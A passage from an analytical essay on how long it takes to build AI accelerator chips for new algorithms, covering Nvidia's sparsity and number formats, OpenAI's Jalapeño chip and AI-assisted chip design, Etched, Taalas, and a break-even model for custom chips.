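At the Hot Chips conference, Nvidia said that the feature also works in the rest of the model and that most models need no changes, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). This broader claim is harder to accept, because when Qin pruned the weights of the same Llama model to 2:4 without retraining, perplexity roughly tripled, and pruning the inputs to its layers nearly doubled it. Nvidia describes Rubin's pattern as more general than the one Blackwell used for 4-bit numbers, and it showed benchmark results close to those of dense models, but it made those measurements itself.

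### Number formats and the Transformer Engine

Shorter number formats took almost as long as sparsity to reach Nvidia's GPUs, but they were much more successful. A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that sets its size and a fraction that sets its precision. Bfloat16 has 8 bits for the exponent and 7 for the fraction, and the usual form of FP8 has 4 and 3. The 4-bit formats can represent only 16 different values, so Nvidia's version, NVFP4, gives every block of 16 numbers a shared scale, which lets a block of small numbers use the whole range of values.

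| Feature | Early result or use | First Nvidia data-centre GPU | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse weights | Pruning paper, 2015 | A100, 2020 (2:4 only) | 5 |
| Bfloat16 | Google's TPUv2, 2017 | A100, 2020 | 3 |
| FP8 | Training in 8-bit floating point at IBM, 2018 | H100, 2022 | 4 |
| 4-bit floating point | Training mostly in 4 bits at IBM, 2020 | Blackwell, 2024 | 4 |
| Transformer Engine | Transformer paper, 2017 | H100, 2022 | 5 |

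The starting dates are debatable. Counting from the 1997 work, pruning took 23 years to reach Nvidia's GPUs. Google already had bfloat16 in a product in 2017 because it designed both the format and the chip for its own use, and Nvidia followed three years later.

Short number formats succeeded because they require little change to the algorithm. A matrix unit for FP8 does the same multiplications in the same order as one for 16-bit numbers, only with smaller multipliers, so nearly every network benefits. Converting Llama 3.1 8B to FP8 without retraining raised its perplexity from 6.31 to 6.36 in Qin's tests and let an H100 process prompts 42 percent faster.

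The Transformer Engine is mainly a way of managing these formats, rather than a circuit that runs transformers. FP8 covers a narrow range, and numbers outside it are lost. The engine therefore combines hardware and software that track how large the numbers in each layer are, scale them to fit, and choose between FP8 and a 16-bit format. Transformers had already been running on GPUs and TPUs since 2017, so the five years in the table were a wait for an improvement, not for a chip that could run the algorithm.

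Nvidia has since adapted its GPUs to transformers in smaller ways. Turning attention scores into proportions requires many exponentials, which the matrix units can't calculate. As those units got faster, this step became a bottleneck. The upgraded Blackwell doubled the speed of exponentials, and Rubin doubled it again for 16-bit numbers. Unlike sparsity, these changes sped up an operation that almost every customer already used.

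### How much of the delay urgency could have removed

Nvidia may have been in no hurry to add sparsity, in which case the five years it took are a poor guide to how quickly a chip could be built for an algorithm that everyone wanted. The dates partly support this objection. *Sparse Neural Networks (2/N)*, a post by the blogger madlag, estimates that Nvidia must have decided on the feature at least two years before it announced the A100 in May 2020. This is an outsider's guess, but it fits the usual length of a chip project. If it is right, up to three of the five years passed before the decision.

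Nvidia could not have used all of that time. The pruning paper appeared in June 2015, and the V100, the first Nvidia GPU with matrix units, came out in 2017. A two-year project that began on the day of publication would barely have finished in time for the V100, and the sparse circuits extend the matrix units, which Nvidia was still designing. The A100 was the next large data-centre GPU, so sparsity missed one generation at most, and Nvidia might have delivered it two or three years earlier if it had been determined to. A company designing its own ASIC doesn't have to wait for a general product's next release to add a feature, as Nvidia did.

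Later history also suggests that demand for sparsity was weak. Six years after the A100, most developers still leave the feature off, even though the hardware is widespread in data centres. Pruning was never as urgent as Google's first TPU, and by the time GPUs supported it, shorter number formats offered a larger gain for less work. So five years is probably too long an estimate for an algorithm with a large, proven advantage.

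But demand was weak partly because of what Nvidia built. Developers could choose only between a dense network and one with exactly half its weights removed in a rigid pattern, and the thirteenfold reduction of 2015 had become a gain of 27 percent in a working language model. Developers' lack of interest shows that this version wasn't worth the effort, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they would have wanted a GPU that could skip any zero. After eleven years, Nvidia's GPUs still can't do that.

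Scattered zeros would have been hard to handle in a GPU even with more urgency, because adding the kind of core that lets Cerebras skip them would be hard without redesigning most of the GPU. A company that sells one chip to many customers also has to justify the chip area that a feature takes from everything else, as AMD's decision to remove sparsity shows. An algorithm that needs only a small change to the matrix unit might get it in the next generation or the one after, but one that needs a different arrangement of memory and arithmetic would probably get only a restricted version of it.

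Whether a restricted version is useful depends on how far the algorithm can be adapted to it. Pruned networks could be adapted because their developers could choose which weights to delete and retrain afterwards. Even so, Nvidia's recipe speeds up only inference. Mishra and colleagues explain that faster training would require the pattern to hold along both the rows and the columns of each weight matrix, since training also uses the matrix's transpose, and that the positions of the zeros might have to change during training. If the learning method itself determined which connections to keep, developers would have much less freedom to make the network fit the pattern.

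## OpenAI's Jalapeño and AI-assisted chip design

Nvidia had to fit sparsity into a chip that it sells to many kinds of customer. OpenAI had more freedom with Jalapeño, its first chip, because it plans to use all of them itself. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that Jalapeño had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, partly thanks to its own AI models. If AI can speed up chip design that much, suitable hardware for a new algorithm may not take long to build. But those nine months were only part of the project, which OpenAI started in mid-2024, and most of the planned chips won't arrive until late 2027.

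### Nine months or sixteen

OpenAI (2026) developed Jalapeño with Broadcom and believes the chip's nine-month development cycle was the fastest ever for a high-performance ASIC on an advanced process. According to the summary at the top of the announcement, the nine months ended in "production", but according to the main text they ended at tape-out. In June OpenAI had only engineering samples.

*OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that design work began in mid-2024 and that OpenAI took about 16 months to get from its first hires to tape-out in November 2025.

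Both figures can be right, because the nine months probably cover detailed design, or the joint work with Broadcom, and leave out about seven months of hiring and early planning. Nine months before November 2025 was February 2025, and OpenAI reports that its engineers began using an AI model, o3-mini, on the design in early 2025. Reuters was also reporting that February that OpenAI would finish the design within the year, so the project was already well under way. The fast schedule of 17 months to first service includes planning and architecture in the same nine months, which now looks optimistic for a company's first chip.

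Shan and colleagues also describe test results from "9 months into the program", but they count from tape-out to August 2026. OpenAI had spent three months on bring-up by then, so the first chips must have arrived around May, the usual six months after tape-out.

| Event | Date | Months from mid-2024 | Months from February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tape-out | November 2025 | 16 | 9 |
| First chips in the laboratory | About May 2026 | 22 | 15 |
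| First published results | August 2026 | 25 | 18 |
| First service, as planned | By December 2026 | 29 | 22 |
| Most of the planned output | End of 2027 | 41 | 34 |

OpenAI may have missed its target date for putting Jalapeño into service. In September 2026, Toyo Keizai's *半導体大手ブロードコム決算に見る｢AI計算資源｣の主役交代* reported that Broadcom had started shipping Jalapeño to OpenAI, but chips can ship months before they serve customers. OpenAI also planned to collect reliability data with data-centre operators until January 2027. On 1 December, according to CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips*, OpenAI was still negotiating to install about 300 megawatts of the chips in a data centre for which the owner was seeking loans. Reuters couldn't confirm that report. No public report up to that date seems to show Jalapeño in service.

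When Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, helped unveil Jalapeño in June, he spoke of gigawatt-scale data centres "beginning in 2026". By August OpenAI expected only a limited number of systems that year and more in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). A rack of 128 chips and the rack of ordinary servers that controls it together need about 160 kilowatts, so 300 megawatts would power about 240,000 chips, not counting cooling.

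OpenAI is also revising the chip before mass production. It ran its August tests on the first stepping, A0, while the factory was making a second, B0, with about 25 percent more performance per watt. Chip companies usually change the letter when they alter the transistors as well as the wiring, so B0 is probably a full respin. Shan and colleagues mention improvements but report no serious error in A0.

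Most of the growth after that will come from what is effectively a third version. Broadcom sees a way for OpenAI to deploy more than 5 gigawatts of the next-generation Jalapeño in 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *Broadcom Sees $230B In AI Revenue By 2028*. Business Standard's *Broadcom raises AI chip sales forecast to $115 billion by 2028* (2026) gives the same amount, but for the whole period through 2028. Tan told analysts he worries about whether customers will install the chips on time (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*).

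### A chip for running language models

TSMC makes Jalapeño on a 3-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* estimates from photographs that the main piece of silicon measures about 840 square millimetres, almost the largest area a factory can print at once. The six HBM stacks around it together hold 216 gigabytes and deliver up to 15.4 trillion bytes a second, Tom's Hardware reports from the Hot Chips conference.

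The chip's peak speed is 3,400 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or about 221 operations for each byte it can fetch from memory. With 8-bit weights, a batch of about 110 inputs keeps Jalapeño's multipliers fully busy, compared with a little over 300 for Google's TPU v7. OpenAI has in effect chosen more memory bandwidth and fewer multipliers, which suits a language model that is generating text.

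Jalapeño multiplies matrices in systolic arrays, as TPUs do, but it can handle smaller matrices without leaving much of the array idle. OpenAI divided the chip into 64 slices, each with its own part of the HBM. Programmers place a model's weights so that each slice mostly reads from its own memory, which takes less time and power than reading from across the chip. A separate network combines the results.

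Each core also has a cache and can reorder its instructions. Google and Groq left out both features to keep their designs simple and predictable. OpenAI included them to avoid the fixed delays that occur when the parts of a more rigid processor wait for each other. The drawbacks are that programmers have to request data well before the cores need it and that the timing is harder to predict.

OpenAI designed the chip around its own experience, but Shan and colleagues insist that it is a general inference chip. It ran language models from other companies, a simulation of flowing liquid and the video game Doom. But it isn't designed for training, and it does the same main operations as earlier accelerators. OpenAI had also been serving language models to the public for years, so it knew what the chip had to calculate, as Google did when it designed the first TPU.

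### Results that OpenAI supplied

OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares the chip with Nvidia's Blackwell generation on three models. The first two columns of figures in the table show Jalapeño's advantage.

| Model | Work per watt at peak throughput | Reduction in response time | Tokens a second per user, Jalapeño | Tokens a second per user, Nvidia |
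|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1.9 times | 1.7 times | 1,459 | 535 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.7 times | 3.6 times | 700 | 169 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.5 times | 3.4 times | 694 | 182 |

OpenAI supplied all the numbers. Shan and colleagues watched the runs of their own firm's benchmark in OpenAI's laboratory, but they didn't run the full set of tests. Each request had a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000. This workload is easier to optimise for than a coding agent's long exchanges, which put more strain on memory and on the software that distributes requests.

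OpenAI also calculated performance per watt from each chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,200 or 1,400 watts for Nvidia's chips. These ratings leave out the rest of the system. A Jalapeño chip needs about 1,250 watts when its share of the racks' power is included.

Nvidia's newer Rubin is a fairer comparison because it uses the same generation of HBM and a similar manufacturing process. Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt than Rubin did in Nvidia's published results from July, and about as many per dollar. Only Rubin's results used a technique in which a model guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them. Both sets of results come from early systems whose software will improve.

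For ordinary language models run in large batches, the hardware penalty of using Blackwell GPUs is at most about a factor of two in energy, and some of that comes from Blackwell's older memory and manufacturing process. Jalapeño's advantage is larger when a single user wants fast answers. A new algorithm with a much larger penalty would gain more from its own chip, but the chip's designers would have less experience to draw on.

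### What Broadcom contributed

OpenAI did the core design, while Broadcom brought specialist knowledge, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). Broadcom provided the networking and turned the design into a layout that a factory could make. Celestica worked on the boards and racks.

Tom's Hardware says designing an ASIC from scratch usually takes 18 to 24 months, less than the two to three years HotHardware gives. By that standard, 16 months is quick but not extraordinary. The article suggests that AI may have helped, but also that Broadcom works faster than other companies because it reuses much of its logic from one customer's chip to the next.

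Reuse removes some risk as well as work. Groq lost a generation of chips partly because its links to other chips were too slow. Jalapeño's links are on a separate, smaller piece of silicon beside the main one, and Broadcom has long made such links. OpenAI's team also had experience, as its leader, Richard Ho, had helped to run Google's TPU programme.

A company with an unfamiliar algorithm could hire Broadcom in the same way, but it would have less to reuse, especially if the algorithm needed a very different kind of memory.

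### Smaller circuits from AI models

OpenAI says AI let its engineers explore more versions of the design and check them faster. It hasn't published a comparison with a similar project done without AI, or an estimate of how many weeks each use of AI saved. Google spent only about ten or eleven months designing its first TPU in 2013 and 2014, long before such AI models existed. Jalapeño's nine months therefore don't prove that AI made a large difference, though it may have, because the TPU was a much simpler chip.

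The reported savings in chip area are easier to assess. In August OpenAI told SemiAnalysis that AI had reduced the area of the matrix unit by 10 percent and the vector unit by 8 percent. In November it again gave 10 percent for the matrix unit, but 13 percent for the vector unit. OpenAI doesn't explain the change, but the later figures cover only standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that designers assemble into logic, so the two sets of figures may not measure the same thing.

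A model redesigned a multiplier to take up about 15 percent less area and finish in one clock cycle instead of two. The model also shrank an adder by about 15 percent without slowing it down. Tests on the manufactured chips confirmed that the new circuits worked.

Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* points out that the savings apply to individual logic blocks, not to the whole chip. A matrix unit that is 10 percent smaller leaves room for about 11 percent more multipliers in the same area. This improves the chip but doesn't bring tape-out closer unless the team was short of space and would otherwise have had to keep shrinking the circuits by hand.

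OpenAI has since done similar work for the chipmaker AMD. OpenAI reports improvements of up to 14 percent in a combined measure of power, performance and area on circuits for AMD's next flagship GPU. It calls this a year of progress in less than five months. AMD has already included some of the changes in a design sent to the factory, which suggests that its engineers trust them. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* notes that OpenAI hasn't revealed whether it used ordinary versions of its models.

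In the AMD work, the AI model started from a working circuit. It rewrote the RTL, then used Synopsys's chip-design software to check that the new version behaved exactly like the old one. A model can try thousands of ideas when software can reject the bad ones automatically. The first circuit for a new algorithm has no older version to match, so engineers would still have to decide what it should do and write a reference model to test it against.

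### From single circuits to whole designs

Researchers were arguing about AI in chip design well before Jalapeño. In 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described in *Nature* a program that learns where to put a chip's large blocks, such as its memories. The program places the blocks one at a time, receives a score for the finished layout, and learns over many attempts which choices lead to high scores. The researchers reported that in under six hours it produced layouts at least as good as human engineers', and Google used it for a later TPU.

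Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method and reported in 2023 that older techniques and a commercial tool usually did better. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied that the group hadn't first trained the program on other chips and had given it far less computing power. *Nature* investigated and kept the paper, with an addendum. Google's use of the program in real chips is good evidence that it works. It isn't good evidence that the program beats the best alternatives, because outsiders can't rerun the comparison on Google's private designs. Even a perfect version would speed up only one step of physical design.

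Language models can in principle do more, since they can write RTL and the tests for it. Nvidia researchers published a set of 783 such tasks in 2025, and the best models of the time, which are now well out of date, solved only about a third of the code-writing tasks on the first attempt.

OpenAI's own tests from November 2026 are more recent but less independent. The company asked five models to speed up two small open-source processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex, and then to design replacements from written requirements. A program simulated each design and scored it zero if it produced wrong answers. The newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest average score on the first task for both processors. All five models did better when they designed a processor from scratch than when they improved the existing one.

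OpenAI suggests caution about that result because the models could leave out features of the original processors that did not improve the score, such as some instructions and performance counters. They could also use up to 16 times the original area, and OpenAI estimated the clock speed without producing a full physical layout. Both processors are tiny compared with an accelerator, which also needs HBM, links to other chips and a way to keep thousands of arithmetic circuits supplied with data. The tests show that models can design a small processor that works in simulation, but they are weak evidence about how soon a model could design a large one that works in a data centre.

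### Kernels written by AI

OpenAI has a stronger case that AI helps program the finished chip. Each new family of models needs new kernels, and some of Jalapeño's have about 3,000 lines of carefully tuned code. Engineers first worked closely with the AI on each kernel, then gave more of the work to a stronger internal version of Codex, OpenAI's coding system.

OpenAI used Codex to get three models running fast on Jalapeño within two months, though none of them was in its original plans. OpenAI had no kernels for the form of attention that DeepSeek R1 uses. According to Shan and colleagues, Codex wrote efficient ones without help from the company's kernel engineers. At some settings, the chip's throughput more than doubled in less than two weeks.

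For selected parts of GPT-OSS, the AI's kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those of human experts. The whole model speeds up by less. If those parts took up half the running time, making them 1.8 times as fast would make the model about 1.3 times as fast, since 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/1.8) ≈ 1.3.

This could matter a great deal for a new algorithm, which would have no existing kernels. AI could also write better kernels for today's GPUs. Some ideas that appear to need a new chip might then turn out to need only better code, and researchers could estimate the real hardware penalty sooner. However, programmers have published a lot of code for attention, including DeepSeek's version, and AI may do less well with operations that have few examples.

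### What faster design can save

Jalapeño's dates make it possible to estimate how much time faster design would save. If AI makes design s times as fast and changes nothing else, then

total time = design time ÷ s + time after tape-out.

The table applies this to the dates from mid-2024. It puts first service at the end of 2026, as planned, and volume at the end of 2027.

| Design | Months to tape-out | Months to first service | Months to volume |
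|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 16 | 29 | 41 |
| Twice as fast | 8 | 21 | 33 |
| Instant | 0 | 13 | 25 |

Halving the design time would save eight months, about a fifth of the wait for volume. Even if a model produced a perfect design in an afternoon, reaching volume would take about two years. The effect on first service would be larger, with instant design cutting the wait by more than half.

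AI could also shorten some of the later work. It already speeds up software development, but Jalapeño's software was good enough for competitive results after three months of bring-up, while OpenAI was still qualifying the hardware for production. Writing kernels even faster would therefore not have put the chip into service much sooner.

Avoiding a respin would save more, about five to eight months in the typical schedules. AI may help here, because it can write more tests in the time available, and a good simulator can reveal that a chip has too little memory bandwidth before anyone pays for masks. OpenAI has a simulator that predicts Jalapeño's speed to within 5 percent, though it could confirm that accuracy only after the chips arrived. The first stepping was running at its target speed and power by late June, within about two months of arriving.

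But some errors still appear only at bring-up. First-silicon success in the Siemens EDA survey fell to 5 percent in 2026 even as AI tools were spreading, though the tools probably didn't cause the fall. OpenAI made a second stepping of Jalapeño despite all its use of AI.

If AI made design instant and also saved the full eight months for a respin, volume production would come 17 months after the start instead of three and a half years, provided that the company could get wafers, HBM and data centres that much earlier. Nobody has come close to achieving either of those savings.

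### New chips every six or nine months

Other companies have announced schedules that sound faster than OpenAI's. Meta said in March 2026 that it would release a new generation of its MTIA accelerator about every six months. Elon Musk said in January 2026 that Tesla was aiming for a nine-month design cycle for the chips in its cars and robots.

A short interval between chips doesn't mean that each one takes a short time. A company can start a new design before it has finished the last, so

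chips in development at once = development time ÷ interval between chips.

If each chip takes two years to develop, a company that releases one every six months has four in development at once. OpenAI's chip generations also overlapped. By August 2026, before the first generation of Jalapeño had entered service, OpenAI was well into the second and had begun planning the third.

The two companies' results so far are less impressive than their plans. Meta has used earlier MTIA chips for years, mainly to choose posts and advertisements, and Broadcom expects it to deploy 3 gigawatts of custom chips through 2028. Yet Shan and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that the accelerator programmes of Meta and Microsoft had not got off the ground, although both began long before OpenAI's. In 2024 Musk expected Tesla's AI5 chip around the end of 2025, but in November 2025 he said Tesla wouldn't have enough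 AI5 chips for its cars until mid-2027.

Frequent releases would still shorten the wait before work could start on a chip for a new algorithm. Nvidia's sparsity feature had to wait for the next large GPU, whereas a company that starts a new design every six months could begin work on a suitable chip within six months of deciding to build one. The chip would then take the full development time. The quickest route would be to change a design already in progress, but this would work only if the team had not yet frozen the RTL and the algorithm needed only a modest change.

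## Deciding when an algorithm is settled enough to build for

A company that starts a new chip every six months still has to choose which algorithm to build it for. If it commits too early, the algorithm may change before the chips arrive, but waiting prolongs the hardware penalty. For a company with a very large computing bill, committing early is usually the smaller risk, because designing a chip costs little compared with what the chip can save.

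### Predicting two to five years ahead

By Dean's 2019 figures, a chip takes 18 to 24 months to build and is used for at least three years, so its designers have to predict machine learning two to five years ahead. A team that began in January 2020 would have installed its first chips around the end of 2021 and needed them to stay useful until the end of 2024. The typical schedule for a leading-edge chip is now 35 months, so designers have to look roughly three to six years ahead.

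Researchers were already posting more than 100 machine learning papers a day when Dean wrote. He recommended bringing chip architects, software engineers and researchers together to discuss what new hardware could make possible and which research trends were emerging. Google also kept its TPUs programmable, so programmers can combine the chips' operations in ways the designers never planned.

A team that began designing a chip in 2020 would probably have predicted the main operation correctly, since today's language models still consist largely of matrix multiplications. But it could easily have misjudged how people would use the models. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, generating text became a large part of what AI chips do, and it needs far more memory bandwidth per operation than training does. Cerebras and Groq had already chosen designs that happened to suit text generation.

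### From programmable to hardwired

Designers can protect themselves against a wrong guess by fixing less of the algorithm in the circuits, at some cost in efficiency.

| Kind of chip | What the circuits fix | Example | Advantage, according to its maker | If the algorithm changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmable accelerator | The balance of arithmetic, memory and links | OpenAI's Jalapeño | 1.5 to 1.9 times the work per watt of Nvidia's Blackwell | Programmers write new kernels, which may run inefficiently |
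| Chip for one architecture | Also the sequence of operations | Etched's Sohu, as planned in 2024 | One chip replaces 20 H100s | The chip can't run the new algorithm |
| Chip for one model | Also the weights | Taalas's HC1 | Almost 9 times the speed of Cerebras's wafer | Even a new version of the same model needs new silicon |

The makers compared their chips with different rivals, so their figures can't be used to rank the approaches. A chip for one architecture performs better because it needs less circuitry for controlling programs, which leaves room for more multipliers. A chip for one model also avoids the usual bottleneck in generating text, because it doesn't have to fetch weights from a separate memory.

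A company can also add specialised features to a programmable chip, as Nvidia did with the Transformer Engine five years after the transformer paper. If the algorithm changes, only the chip area used for those features is wasted.

### Etched's transformer-only chip

Gavin Uberti, Rob Wachen and Chris Zhu left Harvard and started Etched in 2022, betting that transformers would become the dominant type of neural network (Hamid, 2026, *Etched*). Hamid's firm, Kleiner Perkins, has invested in the company. In June 2024, Etched's post *Etched is Making the Biggest Bet in AI* described a planned chip, Sohu, that would run transformers but not convolutional networks, recurrent networks or the systems that choose advertisements on Instagram. Etched wrote that its chips would be "useless" if another architecture replaced transformers.

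Etched justified the bet by counting transistors. An H100 has about 270,000 multiply-add circuits for matrices. At 10,000 transistors each, they account for 2.7 billion of the chip's 80 billion transistors, or about 3 percent. Etched attributed most of the rest to programmability. That overstates the possible gain, because much of the rest is memory and connections to other chips, which a transformer chip also needs.

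Etched also expected Sohu to use over 90 percent of its peak speed, compared with about 30 percent for a GPU. That would account for a factor of three in its claim that one Sohu could replace 20 H100s. The remaining factor of nearly seven would have to come from extra multiplier circuits. Etched had no finished chip in 2024, so these figures were predictions.

The predictions also depended on how people would use transformers. Etched assumed prompts of 2,048 tokens and answers of 128. If a chip running Llama 70B processes one such prompt together with the next token of 127 other answers, it does about 304 trillion operations while reading 212 billion bytes of weights and stored results. That is over 1,400 operations per byte, more than the 295 an H100 needs to keep its multipliers busy. But models that write long chains of reasoning spend much more of their time generating text, which lowers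 the ratio. So even if transformers remain in use, a chip designed with many multipliers could have too little memory bandwidth to keep them busy.

By 2026 Etched had broadened its plans. Its *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) emphasises two features that don't depend on transformers. One is arithmetic circuits that run at less than half the usual voltage. Hamid explains that halving the voltage cuts a circuit's switching power to about a quarter, so a chip can run more circuits without overheating. The other is a fast pool of memory that the chips in a cluster share, which helps generate text.

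Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Etched* adds that the system runs Mamba, an architecture that replaces attention with a running summary of the text so far. In 2024, Etched had named Mamba's family of architectures as a threat to its chips. Press reports, including Infobae's *Etched evalúa ofertas que la valúan hasta en 50.000 millones de dólares* (2026), still call the chip transformer-only. They are probably repeating the 2024 description, because Etched (2026) announced in August that its machines were already running "non-transformer designs". Either the designers made the chip more flexible before tape-out, or it had always been more flexible than Etched's marketing suggested.

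Etched delivered its first rack to Jane Street, a trading firm, in July 2026. That was 37 months after its seed funding in June 2023, according to Sacra, a private-company research firm. This is close to the typical schedule, even though Etched reports that its first silicon worked, which should have saved the months needed for a respin. Specialising in transformers evidently didn't make the chip much quicker to build.

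Etched says it has more than $1 billion in customer contracts, and in October it was discussing an investment that would value it at $40–50 billion. Its performance is still hard to judge because, as *Jane Street Leads Etched’s $700 Million Round at a $21 Billion Mark* (2026) points out, the first customer also led the August funding round and the company's technical case is not an independent benchmark.

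### Taalas and the two-month chip

Taalas, a Toronto company founded in 2023, builds the weights of a single model into the chip itself. Its first chip, HC1, contains Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta with 8 billion weights. TSMC makes the chip on a 6-nanometre process, and it has 53 billion transistors, according to Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization*. The weights are stored in mask ROM, a memory whose contents are set by the masks used to make the chip, so they can't be changed afterward.

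HC1 produces about 17,000 tokens a second for one user, by Taalas's own measurements. At two operations per weight, this takes 272 trillion operations a second, little more than a quarter of an H100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers. Memory traffic would be the bottleneck on an ordinary chip. Even with 8-bit weights, the chip would have to read 136 trillion bytes a second, 40 times an H100's bandwidth. HC1 avoids this traffic because each weight is beside the circuit that uses it.

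The chip is partly adjustable. It has some ordinary on-chip memory for results stored during a conversation and for small sets of additional weights, which let a company adapt the model to a particular task. Programmers can also choose how much text the model processes at once, according to kaitchup in *Taalas HC1*.

Taalas says it can go from a model it has never seen to working cards in about two months. It changes only a few of the chip's metal layers for each model. *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) traces the idea to the structured ASICs of the early 2000s. Their manufacturers prepared wafers with standard transistors and added each customer's wiring last.

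The timing is plausible. If the factory has wafers waiting that need ten more masks, counting from the first layer that changes, finishing them takes 10 to 15 days at 1 to 1.5 days per mask. Making the masks takes about two weeks. Together, these leave roughly a month to convert the model, package the chips and test the cards. Packaging should be quicker than usual because HC1 has no HBM.

But the two months don't include designing the base chip, the part that stays the same from one model to the next. Taalas presented HC1 in February 2026, two to three years after the company was founded, and the model built into it had by then been public for 19 months. A new model can reuse the base chip only if it needs the same operations in much the same arrangement. For a new algorithm, Taalas would probably have to design another base chip, which would take about as long as designing any other chip.

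Larger models are also harder to build for. HC1 measures 815 square millimetres, almost the largest size a factory can print, and holds only 8 billion weights. According to kaitchup, Taalas has only simulated running DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights, on 30 chips at 12,000 tokens a second, although Wccftech's *This New AI Chipmaker Taalas Hard Wires AI Models Into Silicon* reports it as an actual run. Each chip would hold about 22 billion weights, nearly three times as many as HC1. The weights would differ from chip to chip, so Taalas would need 30 versions of the changing layers.

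To fit the weights on HC1, Taalas stores them as a mix of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers. BestHub lists the effect of this on difficult tasks as an open question. The effect could be large, since rounding to 3 bits caused an error of about 27 percent in Qin's example with random numbers.

No outside group seems to have tested the two-month claim. A group could test it convincingly by giving Taalas an unfamiliar model, timing how long the cards take to arrive, and comparing the cards' answers with the original model's. The delay matters because companies replace models often. If a company uses a model for six months, hardwired chips could run it for at most four of those months.

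AMD agreed to buy Taalas in August and had completed the purchase by 19 November (AMD, 2026). The price could reach $2.9 billion, of which $1.4 billion depends on conditions, according to *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026). AMD plans to use the technology alongside its GPUs but hasn't named a product or a date. Futurum thinks AMD also wanted the two-month cycle. Pairing hardwired chips with GPUs would limit the loss when a model goes out of date, since the GPUs could run its successor while the factory made new hardwired ones.

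### How low the odds can be

A company can compare the cost of a chip with the saving it expects. Let C be the cost of the chip programme and S the yearly saving once the chips are in use. L is the number of years they stay useful, and q is the probability that the algorithm survives in a form they can run. On average, building the chip pays when

q × S × L > C.

Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on computing and would have to pay $500 million to design a chip. Running a new algorithm on its own chips would cut the bill by two thirds, after paying for the chips themselves, so S is about $6.7 billion a year. If the chips last for Dean's minimum of three years, the total saving is $20 billion. The company should therefore build if q is above $0.5 billion ÷ $20 billion, which is 2.5 percent, or 1 in 40.

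The result changes a lot with the company's size and with how much it has to promise in advance.

| Case | Saving over the chips' life | Lowest q that justifies building |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion yearly bill, three years of use | $20 billion | 2.5% |
| The same, but one year of use | $6.7 billion | 7.5% |
| The same as the first, plus $3 billion committed to wafers and memory | $20 billion | 17.5% |
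| $1 billion yearly bill, three years of use | $2 billion | 25% |
| $250 million yearly bill, three years of use | $0.5 billion | 100% |

Etched made a similar calculation in 2024, arguing that a 1 percent improvement would justify a $50–100 million chip when a model costs more than $10 billion to run. The arithmetic is right for a chip at that cost, since 1 percent of $10 billion is $100 million. But a 1 percent improvement would not repay a $500 million programme in three years.

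A single value for q doesn't reflect that an algorithm can go out of use at any time. Suppose there is an even chance each year that something better replaces it, and the chips take three years to arrive and then last three more. If we count a year of use only when the algorithm survives to the end of that year, the expected use is 1/16 + 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.11 years. This is worth about $730 million to the company in the first row, still more than the chip costs to design.

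The saving also depends on what the company would do without the chip, and the example assumes it would keep using the old algorithm. If the new one needed a hundredth of the operations and had a hardware penalty of 10, the company could switch at once on existing chips and reduce its bill to $1 billion. A custom chip would then save only another $900 million a year, and q would have to be at least 18.5 percent. A very large reduction in operations can therefore weaken the case for a custom chip, unless people use the algorithm much more once it is cheap.

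If the company waits a year for research to settle whether the algorithm works, it could avoid wasting $500 million on a bad one, but it may lose a year of savings if the algorithm is good. Assuming a later start doesn't extend the chips' useful life, starting at once is better when q is above about 7 percent.

These thresholds are easy to meet for an algorithm that has already trained a large network, but hard to meet for an idea in a new paper. At the rate Dean gave, researchers post more than 36,000 machine learning papers a year, and very few change how companies train their models. Even a rich company has few experienced chip teams, so it can't start a project for every idea that might have a one-in-forty chance.

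### If the inventor keeps the algorithm secret

Secrecy would stop most chip companies from starting. Nvidia can't add a feature for an algorithm it doesn't know about, and a start-up can't raise money to build a chip for one. Everyone except the inventor might wait until the method leaked or another group found it.

The inventor would wait longer only if it were a small company. A company with a $10 billion computing bill could pay for the chip from its own savings and hire a partner such as Broadcom under a confidentiality agreement. With a bill of $500 million, the saving over three years would be $1 billion, and q would have to reach 50 percent. A company that size would have good reason to license the method or join a larger company.

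The inventor may not have to reveal much to its partner. The designers of a programmable chip need to know which operations to support and how much data those operations use, but not why the method learns well. AI companies already share sensitive information with chip designers. Etched says it made design decisions with leading AI companies and ran terabytes of realistic traffic through its simulator. A chip with the algorithm fixed in its circuits would reveal more to the partner and to anyone who took the chip apart.

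Secrecy makes q harder to estimate, because outside researchers can't find the algorithm's weaknesses. The inventor's staff may also be too optimistic about it.

### If the early evidence is weak

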